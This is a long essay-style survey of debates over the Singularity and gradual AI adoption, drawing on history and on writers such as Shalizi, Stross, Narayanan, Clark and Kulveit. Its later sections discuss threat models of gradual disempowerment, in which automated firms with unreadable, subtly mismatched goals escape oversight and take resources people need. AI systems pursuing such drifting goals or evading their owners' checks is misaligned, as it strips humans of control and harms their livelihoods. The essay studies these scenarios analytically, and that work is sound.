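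The futurist Mark Pesce also defends the gradual view. In *Peri-Singular* (2026), he recalls a dinner about six years after Vinge's 1993 essay at which Vinge roared at him that he was a "GRADUALIST". Pesce accepts the Singularity but wonders how a seemingly instantaneous change would look to someone living through it. Mass extinctions that look instantaneous in the rocks took thousands of years or more. He adds that a sudden transition only completes a long preparation, as crystals form in a solution that is already saturated. The crystal comparison supports the idea that early forms of post-Singularity social structures could appear beforehand. But geological processes are slow for physical reasons that may not apply to software, and Pesce writes that by 2026 the rate of change had begun to overwhelm people's ability to manage it.

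Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded to Altman's essay almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025). His main objection is that once AI is better at everything, it will do the new jobs as well as the old ones, except where the point is that a human does them. He argues that new jobs replaced old ones in the past because machines were tools and people remained the most capable agents. He compares this with chess, where people working with programs beat programs alone for a brief period, until the people no longer added anything. He therefore sees no reason to expect the slow merger of humans and machines that Altman describes.

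Mowshowitz also disputes the assumption that society will adapt, because people can't adapt to something that kills them or takes away the resources they need. On the new social contract, he thinks a very rich society might well treat its less fortunate members generously, but nothing would force the powerful to do so. The cycle of adoption doesn't explain why they would, since firms adopt AI for profit and sharing the proceeds requires a different motive, which Altman does not identify.

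Altman reported hearing from scientists that AI had made them two or three times more productive. If so, Hanson asked, shouldn't their wages have risen as much? Mowshowitz put the question to o3-pro, an OpenAI model, and got the answer that contracts and bargaining hold pay back, so a worker might get a 10 per cent rise, years late. That may be right, and if so, the gains from a gradual transition would reach owners and customers long before they reach employees.

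Mowshowitz himself gives the fullest defence of Altman's silence on policy. He argues that the world is not yet rich enough to adopt the new policies, and that anyone who names them now invites attack over painful trade-offs that may never become necessary. If people remain in control, they can settle the matter later, with superintelligent help. He considers the argument against naming policies strong, but it depends on people still being in control when they choose.

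### Several steps instead of one

Altman also predicted that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026. That has happened, at least in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists recent examples, including a proof about fluid equations and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. The report is about what happens after AGI, which it defines as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as something that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years.

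They doubt that the arrival of AGI would cause a single, all-important change because, if progress keeps accelerating past the human level, AGI will be one event among many. Society will then face a series of transformations as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another. This view rules out one big step but doesn't establish how much time would pass between the transformations.

The report's idea of "Cognitive Industrialization" bears more directly on institutions. Better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if AI became no more capable than it is now, the mental work it can already do would become a commodity, as textiles did, with many interchangeable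 suppliers.

A department with no human staff could therefore become affordable during a pause in research, and firms would have time to reorganise around a technology that had stopped changing. Genewein and colleagues say costs might fall less because useful work may require ever larger models, or because attackers and defenders in computer security may spend the savings trying to outdo each other. Tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

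With low confidence, they think AI is more likely to level off before AGI or to progress fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence than to stall exactly at the human level. They cannot rule out an intelligence explosion, which might make the transition to superintelligence quite rapid. They also assume that researchers will make the systems sufficiently safe, and they leave the effects on society largely to others. Their report makes a gradual path for the technology credible, but it is not evidence that courts or welfare systems would keep up.

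Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described this cycle inside one firm in a lecture he gave in Oxford in May and published in *Import AI 458* (Clark 2026). He had gone on paternity leave in November 2025 and came back in late February to find that some colleagues no longer wrote code. A new model, Opus 4.6, was good enough for them to hand over the work, and they now managed it and checked its output. The amount of code grew so much that the company had to build new tools to test it. Some teams planned to hire different numbers and kinds of people. In one experiment, one researcher set the initial directions for nine AI agents, which then did the research. According to Clark, Anthropic feels more like a company of 40,000 people than one of 4,000.

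All of this closely matches the first half of the cycle, and it happened within months. But Clark is an insider with a stake in the product, and the comparison with 40,000 people is an impression rather than a measurement. Anthropic is also about the most favourable case one could find, because much of its work is software and its staff build the model they use. An insurer or a hospital would need to change more and would have less freedom to do so.

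Clark describes an ordinary process of adoption that leads up to something like Vinge's runaway. He predicts autonomous companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue by November 2027, and AI systems that design their own successors by the end of 2028. He thinks the second step could bring a machine economy that separates from the human one.

### The slow end of the view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept much the same mechanism but expect it to take decades. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they say that calling AI normal does not understate its impact. They mean to oppose both utopian and dystopian visions, because these tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

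In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A laboratory can invent a better model in months. Turning it into a product that works reliably in a hospital or a bank takes longer. Diffusion, the spread of that product through firms and households, takes longest because people have to learn new skills and rearrange their work. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their plants around the motors decades later. Faster invention does not shorten diffusion much. On the role of labour, Narayanan predicts that everything will change "yet mostly stay the same".

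In remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan cites figures that Altman disclosed as evidence of slow diffusion. On a given day, fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users had been using the more capable reasoning models. But users had to select those models themselves, so the low figures may reflect that extra step more than how long a company takes to reorganise.

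The claim about institutions goes further than the claim about speed. A course page at Aalborg University summarizes it as the view that existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control. According to the page, a country such as Denmark can mostly adapt its current regulations if this view is right, but may need entirely new institutions if it is wrong. On the Princeton view, then, law and custom would shape AI as much as AI shaped them, and the cycle could run for decades without producing a post-Singularity structure or leading to a Singularity.

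It is hard to say what would refute this view. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) presents it as a worldview opposed to the superintelligence worldview, and allows that each can seem tautological to those who hold it. They found it strange that readers had adopted their view because a single product, GPT-5, disappointed them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) adds a condition, calling the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He does not expect recursive self-improvement to be one, and says he is not losing sleep over it. Still, the condition makes the slow view a forecast for as long as present patterns last, without guaranteeing that they will.

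The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier technologies, let alone normal. This is a fair objection to predicting AI's eventual effects from its early pace. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades towards something very much like AGI, which could replace people in much of their work. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and the post asks what is left for them once machines replace brains as well. If that reading is correct, the slow view differs from Altman's mainly in timing.

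Altman, Clark, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect capabilities to reach society through products, and people to reorganise their work around them. Clark describes staff moving into a "verification layer" above a growing amount of machine work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They disagree about whether that layer will last. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a permanent feature of a well-run economy, because people remain responsible for what the machines do. Clark reports that one of the largest tasks at Anthropic is working out how people can productively get out of the way, since they are often what slows the systems down.

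Applying the growth test to the hours people spend on checking would show whether a firm is becoming a company without staff or has only created a new kind of office work. Either could happen during a slow and orderly adoption of AI, so the pace of adoption alone cannot show which one it will lead to.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through such a sequence to its end. Manfred Macx gives his inventions away, is supported by grateful people who profit from them, and shields himself from lawsuits with thousands of companies that run on scripts and own one another. A group of uploaded lobsters asks him for asylum, and he finds them work in space, which raises the question of legal rights for copied minds. His daughter Amber uses a company and a trust to escape her mother's control, and later a copy of her travels to another star while the original stays behind.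 Each of these arrangements solves an immediate problem, but eventually the economy runs on rules that unmodified humans cannot follow, and the machine intelligences that flourish in it take apart the inner planets to build computers. The novel shows how a series of practical steps could lead to this outcome without any one of them looking like the Singularity, though as fiction it is no evidence that the outcome is likely. The travellers aboard the starship cannot agree on whether the Singularity has happened yet, and one of them dates it to 1969, when the first packets of data crossed the network that became the internet.

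## The view that they have existed since the industrial revolution

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, dates the Singularity much earlier than the traveller in *Accelerando* who chose 1969. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) wrote that the Singularity is what people call the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the close of 1918. In physics, an event's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it, so the title means that the Singularity is among the causes of the present. On this view, people have lived with fully formed post-Singularity institutions for about a century, so there is no need to search for early forms of them.

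### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but he argued that the nineteenth century had each of the features of the Singularity in science fiction. In his account, technology grew exponentially, yet even geniuses could not extrapolate it far ahead. Social organisation, the natural environment and people's ways of thinking changed profoundly. Age-old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines.

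The last two items on Shalizi's list are about institutions. He wrote that the period created "vast, inhuman distributed systems" for information processing, communication and control, by which he meant the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, public or private. He said that these systems treat people as disposable, including those whose minds and bodies make them up, and that they tend relentlessly to expand.

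A market can be called inhuman, even though it consists of people buying and selling, because no person in it does the overall calculation. After a bad harvest in one country, a baker in another pays more for flour and perhaps bakes smaller loaves without knowing why the price rose, and nobody has worked out how much less bread the baker's town should eat.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* paper that Shalizi co-wrote, turned this into a general account. It takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the idea that a price compresses a great deal of knowledge about production into one usable number. Elections similarly summarize opinions, and official categories summarize populations. All these summaries are "lossy", meaning they leave out detail that nobody can recover from them. Before 2008, for example, central banks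 watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up.

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), which the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote with Shalizi for the Knight Institute, retells a case from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. Honest traders gained because they knew what they were buying. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a more lucrative grade, at the expense of the farmers they bought from. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how. Some people in Chicago deliberately profited from the grading, so a system can be inhuman in Shalizi's sense and still serve particular people very well.

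Shalizi's checklist leaves out much of what other writers mean by the Singularity. Bostrom separated three claims about it, and only unpredictability clearly fits the nineteenth century. Technical progress was fast by earlier standards but nowhere near vertical, and Shalizi denied that the new systems were superhuman minds. He wrote of their "drive" to expand because "purpose" seemed too human a word for things that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". He therefore uses "Singularity" much as Turchin did, for a shift to new forms of organisation. Anyone who agrees with Vinge that superhuman minds are the essence of the Singularity can accept the whole checklist and still say that the Singularity lies ahead.

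### A slow Singularity

The change probably didn't stop in 1918, when most homes still lacked electricity and no one had built an electronic computer. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, keeps Shalizi's argument but drops the end date. He thinks we are somewhere in the middle of a "Slow Singularity", in which mechanised workshops, electrification, computers and now AI are successive rounds of one transformation. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who has also taken up Shalizi's post, divides the period after 1750 into two stages. In his account, the years to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns into which the human world is likely to grow.

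Farrell agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that new technology spreads slowly, but he puts more weight on politics. He argues that adoption takes so long because it can require profound social and economic change, and people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. He says his position is much easier to reach from *AI as Normal Technology* than from *AI 2027*, but is not a midpoint between them.

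On this view, large language models are the newest social structure of the same kind as markets and bureaucracies. According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers. Shalizi (2025) describes these models as less like minds than like a new form of information retrieval. The *Science* paper grants that an artificial system might one day investigate the world and form new goals as people do, but denies that large models are such systems. That judgement dates from March 2025 and fits chatbots better than AI agents.

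Farrell and Shalizi don't expect AI to produce a bureaucracy without people, because officials at every level have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. For example, the agency that ran America's public works in the 1930s had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation could settle the right mixture. Software can optimise only after somebody has made that choice. They also point out that statistical models do well on average and badly on rare cases, while a good official uses an odd case to rethink the rule. These are reasons to think that a government without officials would govern badly, though a ruler who cared more about obedience than about handling odd cases well might still want one.

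### Corporations as slow AI

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany in December 2017, Stross said that artificial intelligence had arrived between 1553 and 1844. He meant corporations, which he called "very old, very slow" AIs. In 1553 English merchants sold shares in a voyage to find a north-east passage to China. In 1844 Parliament began to let people register a company for a fee, where previously they had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross read out an eighteenth-century legal definition of a corporation as a body of many individuals that has perpetual succession and can act in several respects as one individual, and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software.

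Stross used the comparison to predict how AI would behave. He described the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because it has no other goal. A corporation has an overt goal, such as making electric cars, and an implicit goal of earning revenue. Without revenue it goes bust or a bigger company buys it. Usually it earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes its managers find it easier to change the world around it. Car makers needed fuel stations, roads and laws against jaywalking, and they paid lobbyists to get rules that favoured cars over buses and trams.

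Although he wrote *Accelerando*, Stross thinks the Singularity will never happen. He regards it as a religious story that depends on too many miracles. He describes much the same institutions as Shalizi does, even though Shalizi says the Singularity has already come and gone.

Stross's figures on company lifespans are poor evidence for Chislenko's forecast that organisations will become temporary. Stross says the lifespan of a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 now. But he attributes this largely to companies taking one another over, and a firm absorbed by a larger one has not dispersed into small units.

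### Whether an institution of people can count

The main objection to treating corporations as superhuman agents is that they are limited by the people in them, who think at human speed and need meetings to coordinate. A corporation can double its research staff only by finding, hiring and training more people. A superintelligence running on computers might think thousands of times faster than a person and copy itself within minutes.

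AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster than ours, minds that think better, and collectives that achieve more by combining many minds. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present group of people. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that corporations are superhuman only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. At other tasks, they range from worse than a single person to as good as a very able one.

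A 1999 chess game illustrates the limit. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote with help from a few strong young players. Together they played far better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won.

A likeness between the goals of corporations and machines doesn't prove much either. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that hypothetical superintelligences sound a lot like modern capitalism, because both pursue a single goal and ignore everything else that people value. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander calls this a good point and accepts that corporations and superintelligences are both non-human optimisers. But he also includes evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness, and politics, which optimises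 for electability. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an eye, so we can infer almost nothing about a system's speed or skill from the fact that it is a non-human optimiser.

Stross answers the point about people by saying that a corporation depends on its staff only as a body depends on its cells. It can replace any employee, even the chief executive, with another person, or with software if that does the job more efficiently. He said that corporations relied entirely on people for their internal operation for their first century and a half, and are now rapidly automating it. If he is right, human staff are not essential to corporations. He has already conceded the point about speed by calling corporations slow, but a slow system can still transform a country over a century.

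Others defend the claim that organisations are intelligent. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts a firm's computers as part of the firm. It argues that organisations are intelligent because economists can model their preferences and because they are effective at getting what they want. The post also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, that organisations are less versatile than people. That is debatable for a large company, which may employ lawyers, chemists and accountants, since hardly anyone has all of those skills.

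Shalizi said that markets and bureaucracies govern people's lives without regard for them, and a slow system made of people can do that. His claim doesn't depend on winning this argument, because he never said that markets and bureaucracies think. Farrell calls them "unliving systems that run on human beings".

The objection is more damaging to the idea that today's corporation is already a post-Singularity structure. A corporation of 1900 did the job of the staffless company, partly by the same means. It was a legal person that outlived its members and worked through written procedures that any trained person could follow. It is less clear whether it could grow without more human labour. Harold Catling, a historian of the spinning mule, estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to process 100 pounds of cotton, and that workers on the automatic machines of about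 1825 needed 135. Output could therefore grow far faster than hours of work, but people still had to mend the broken threads, and the British cotton industry kept taking on workers. The industrial corporation had the legal form of a staffless company and the beginnings of its economics, but it was still far from running without people.

### A society of machine minds

Software can remove the limit on copying. James Evans, a sociologist who co-wrote the *Science* paper, took the argument in that direction a year later. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit of thought and left individual brains much as they were. They reject the picture of a single mind that improves itself until it is godlike. Among primates, intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge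 build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in their view the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

This position is close to Shalizi's but differs from it in large ways. Shalizi places one Singularity in the past and calls its products unintelligent. Evans and colleagues describe a series of explosions that began long before industry, regard the results as intelligent, and say the next one has already started. They also treat AI agents as minds that can belong to a society. A year earlier, Evans had co-written a paper that called it fundamentally misconceived to discuss large models as intelligent agents.

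They write that an agent with a hard task can start copies of itself, give each copy a different part of the work, and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can set up its own group, and each group breaks up once it has solved its problem. Chislenko's "teleological threads" were supposed to work almost exactly this way. Such an organisation would also meet the growth test that Silicon Valley failed in 1998, as long as people did not have to check every copy's work.

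Most of the experimental evidence that Evans and colleagues offer concerns what happens inside single models. In a study with other researchers, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between several viewpoints before they answer, even though training had rewarded such models only for accuracy. The researchers then amplified this conversational style and concluded that it contributed to the models' better results on hard problems. These findings help explain how a model solves a puzzle, but they are weak evidence that thousands of agents could keep a court or a market going for decades.

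They don't expect such institutions to form by themselves. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They want people to design similar roles for agents. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and one government AI might check another. People would remain in these institutions alongside the agents, unlike in the forecast of firms and governments without staff.

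### What came before farming

Evans and colleagues make their forecast conditional on AI following the path of earlier transitions, and Shalizi's argument depends entirely on a precedent, so the order of events in past transitions matters to both. If new institutions form only after the technology that makes them useful, nobody should expect post-Singularity structures before superintelligence. The obvious cases to check are the beginning of farming and the industrial revolution, both of which Hanson uses to estimate how far growth rates can jump.

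Archaeologists have found that some people in the Middle East lived in villages for more than 4,000 years before anyone in the region depended on domesticated crops. People used to assume that humans first learned to farm and then settled down, built temples and founded states. From about 13,000 BC, people whom archaeologists call Natufians lived in the Levant in hamlets of round houses with stone foundations. They hunted gazelle, gathered wild cereals and buried their dead close to their homes. Domesticated wheat and barley, which keep their seeds on the stalk until somebody harvests them, became established only around 8500 BC.

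In about 9500 BC, people at Göbekli Tepe in south-eastern Turkey began to put up rings of carved stone pillars, some more than five metres tall. The animal bones and plant remains at the site come from wild species, so the builders were hunter-gatherers, yet they managed to assemble a large workforce, feed it and keep it to a plan. Klaus Schmidt, who led the excavation, thought that such gatherings came before farming and helped push people into it. He also thought that nobody lived at the site. Later excavators found what look like houses, which counts against that view, but the monuments still date from before domestication.

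Farming made tax-funded states possible, but most farmers lived without them for thousands of years. The first cities with officials, taxes and written accounts developed in southern Mesopotamia between about 3500 and 3000 BC, some 5,000 years after people domesticated crops. In the meantime, people lived for about a thousand years at Çatalhöyük, a large farming settlement in Turkey where archaeologists have found no palace. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that cereals are easy to tax because they ripen above ground at a predictable time and keep well in storage.

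### What came before steam

The industrial case is easier to date because its institutions left written records. The table lists some of the main events in order, mostly from Britain, where steam power first became important.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1351 | Parliament limits wages in England, where many people already work for pay |
| 1553 | English merchants sell shares in a trading voyage |
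| From about 1650 | Households in north-west Europe begin to work longer hours for money, according to Jan de Vries |
| 1712 | Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumps water out of a mine |
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright starts a water-powered cotton mill |
| 1776 | James Watt's improved steam engines go into commercial use |
| 1833 | Parliament creates factory inspectors |
| 1883 | Germany makes sickness insurance compulsory for many workers |
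| 1911 | Britain introduces national insurance against sickness and unemployment |
| 1918 | Britain gives the vote to all men over 21 and many women over 30 |

De Vries, an economic historian, calls the change in household work the "industrious revolution". He wanted to explain why people in England and the Netherlands increasingly left more possessions when they died, such as clocks, crockery and curtains, although a day's wage bought little more than before. He argued that people worked more days, and that women and children took on more paid work, so that the family could buy cloth, tea and sugar. Historians disagree about how widespread this was, because there are few records of working hours before 1800. If de Vries is right, people had started to organise their lives around selling labour and buying goods well before most of them had seen a factory.

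The joint-stock company also existed long before steam power, but for much of that time it had little to do with manufacturing, and it did not grow steadily into the modern corporation. In 1720 Parliament banned such companies unless they had official authority, and repealed the ban only in 1825. Families and small partnerships owned most of the early cotton mills. Companies with many shareholders became important to British industry largely through the railways, which cost far more than a few partners could raise.

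Measures that protected people from the new economy, or gave them a share in its wealth and government, mostly came after it. Britain got its first factory inspectors 62 years after Arkwright's mill. Farrell and colleagues note a similar delay with other technologies. Editors, peer review and libel law tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators tempered those of markets, but people inside and outside these industries had to work for a long time to establish them.

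Welfare fits this pattern less well. England had required parishes to collect a tax for the poor since 1601, an early form of public support. In 1834, with industrialisation well under way, Parliament made that support harsher and pushed many of the poor into workhouses. An early form can therefore last more than two centuries and then shrink just as the economy starts to produce far more wealth.

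In both transitions, some social structures appeared before the technology and others after it. The early ones were mostly arrangements that people could already use with the tools they had. People could live in villages before farming if wild food was plentiful, and investors could buy shares in wooden ships before there were railways. The later structures either needed a surplus that the new technology produced or responded to a grievance that it caused. If the same holds for AI, firms run largely by software could appear well before superintelligence, because each step towards them can be profitable with existing tools. An income detached from work would come late, after many people had lost their wages and organised to demand something in return. This is only a reasonable guess, since it is based on two transitions.

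### Early forms that led nowhere

Historians identify early forms in hindsight. Natufian villages interest us because farming later began in the same region. Yet many Natufian groups seem to have returned to a more mobile life before it did, so even there the change from villages to farming was not continuous. In Japan, the Jōmon people made pottery and lived in settled villages for thousands of years without full-scale farming, until rice growing arrived from the mainland in the first millennium BC. Someone who studied only Japan would be unlikely to see settled villages as a first step towards farming.

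The Dutch Republic raises the same problem for the industrial case. By the middle of the seventeenth century it had widespread wage labour, keen consumers and a stock exchange where investors traded shares in a permanent joint-stock company. It had most of the early social structures that Britain had, and in some respects better ones. But steam-powered industry spread in the Netherlands decades later than in Britain or Belgium.

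Forecasting from an early form of a social structure requires knowing how often societies that had it went on to develop the full structure. Histories usually start with societies that developed the full structure, so they show how often those societies had the early form first. Suppose 20 regions had settled villages and only 4 of them went on to invent farming. A historian who starts from those 4 will find villages in every one and may conclude that villages lead to farming, although only a fifth of the regions with villages invented it. Nobody has a complete count for either transition, because societies in which nothing further happened attract less attention and sometimes leave fewer remains.

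Shalizi ended his post with Hegel's owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an era only when it is nearly over. If so, his checklist is a poor tool for anyone still in the middle of a transition. An observer in Amsterdam in 1650 who tried to guess the institutions of an industrial society might have listed the stock exchange and the wage contract, but the Dutch East India Company, which had its own army and warships and made treaties with foreign rulers, would have looked just as promising. Companies of that kind had almost disappeared by the time factories and railways had spread across Europe.

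## The view that gradual change leads to institutions that no longer need people

The Dutch East India Company ruled people in Asia who had no say in what it did, but it could not have lasted long without sailors, soldiers, clerks and investors. Every other institution of the farming and industrial eras also depended on many people to keep working, paying and obeying, which gave them some power over it, however badly it treated them. Several writers argue that AI will gradually end this dependence. If they are right, machine-run firms and states that do not need their citizens could arrive without superintelligence.

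*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. The title refers to the loss of human influence over institutions as AI gradually replaces the human work they depend on. The process begins with the same adoption cycle that Altman and Clark describe, in which a firm buys a partial capability, reorganises around it and then buys more, but the paper disagrees with them about where the cycle ends.

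### How people influence institutions without trying

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People bring it about partly on purpose, when they vote, strike or choose one product over another, and partly without trying, because institutions cannot run without their labour and thought. A government that ruins its workforce loses its tax revenue, and a dictator cannot use an army that refuses to shoot. The unintended influence may matter more, but it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

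On this view, if AI takes over the labour and the thinking, people lose much of their influence, both deliberate and unintended. AI will also be better at producing whatever harmful results a system already rewards, such as addictive products. Problems in the economy spread to government and culture, and back again. If all three drift far enough from serving people, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and eventually they may be unable to feed themselves.

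In the economy, people have influence because they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. A café serves the coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, most of the economy's income will no longer reach people as wages. Firms have strong reasons to switch, since rivals who automate will undercut them, and software doesn't require a minimum wage or years of training. Fewer people will also train for a job that may soon disappear, and the resulting shortage of workers makes automation more attractive.

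In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Rising pay would therefore not show that workers were safe. The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some cannot afford necessities.

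The account of culture is more speculative. It treats beliefs and customs as competing to spread from person to person. A belief that destroys its believers usually dies out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. That limit weakens if AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on. The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies will now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But people wrote those posts because they found Sydney interesting, and it did little harm.

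Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make governments more inclusive. AI could remove that need, and rulers would no longer have to depend on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. It could also detect unrest before it spread. Elections could continue, but ministers would rely on AI to draft new laws and even to explain existing ones.

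This account makes the past look kinder than it was. Slave-owning societies needed the labour of the people they enslaved. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work on public education the paper cites, traces many school systems to rulers who wanted to teach obedience after internal conflict. Rulers who depended on people had a reason to keep them productive and compliant, and people had to organise to win rights. The argument still holds, because organising works best when others need you, and an employer loses nothing when workers whom nobody needs go on strike.

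### Why nobody has to intend it

A healthy system may correct a failing one, as when a government restrains companies, but the failing system can also influence the healthy one. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages, but they become more dependent on the state while it no longer relies on their taxes.

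None of this requires a hostile AI or a sudden jump in ability. A system only has to be somewhat cheaper or better than a person at the task in hand. A manager who buys scheduling software wants to cut costs, and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening wants patient company. Neither means to weaken humanity, and the software may do exactly what each asked. For this reason Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system obey its user would not be enough. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Firms gain more from evading a rule when it takes more of their profit.

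### From the battery factory to the production web

Scott Alexander described the economic part of this process nine years earlier in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include a mother who drives her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without benefiting any people.

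Alexander raised an objection to his own story. The first company has to sell to people, its suppliers sell to a company that sells to people, and so on, so every chain of orders should end with something a person wants, and every chain of investment should lead back to a human investor. He thought this could fail only by accident. One company might turn steel into mining robots while another used mining robots to produce steel, and the two could keep trading even if no one else wanted either product. Or a long chain of companies might distort people's wishes a little at each link. If each of a hundred links preserved 99 per cent of the original purpose, for example, only about 37 per cent would be left at the end.

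He also thought governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, which would be a very good outcome for a while. He worried that regulators, who already struggle with companies that look for loopholes, would do far worse against companies more intelligent than they are. He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. His scenario therefore applies only if there is no early intelligence explosion.

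AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) added a reason why stopping any one company would not help. In its scenario, software that advises managers ends up doing their jobs, and firms that do not use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another because they can close deals faster, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms. They sell people plenty of goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. Even their own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these firms for basic needs. The firms then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people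 need to survive.

Critch retold the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom. Stricter countries then either relax their rules or lose importance. Each version ends the same way. He compared the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it does not matter who is in front. Similarly, if a government closes one firm, a competitor can take over its customers.

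Besides competition, however, all the versions involve firms whose real goals are encoded during training in numbers that nobody can read. The machines are not hostile, but their goals don't quite match their owners'. Software that faithfully pursued the shareholders' interests could automate a firm just as fully, and it would have some reason to spare the air that shareholders breathe. That reason might be too weak, since companies already pollute their shareholders' air because each bears only a small part of the damage it causes.

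### How long a growth advantage takes

The speed of such a takeover depends on how much faster the automated firms grow than other firms. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-run firms produce 1 per cent of output and grow by 10 per cent a year, while all other firms grow by 3 per cent. The ratio of AI-run output to other output starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.03 each year. AI-run firms reach half of output when (1.10/1.03)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03), or about 70 years. If they grow by 50 per cent a year instead, they reach half in about 12 years.

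| AI-run firms' share of output | Years needed at 10% growth | Years needed at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 35 | 6 |
| 50% | 70 | 12 |
| 91% | 105 | 18 |
| 99% | 140 | 24 |

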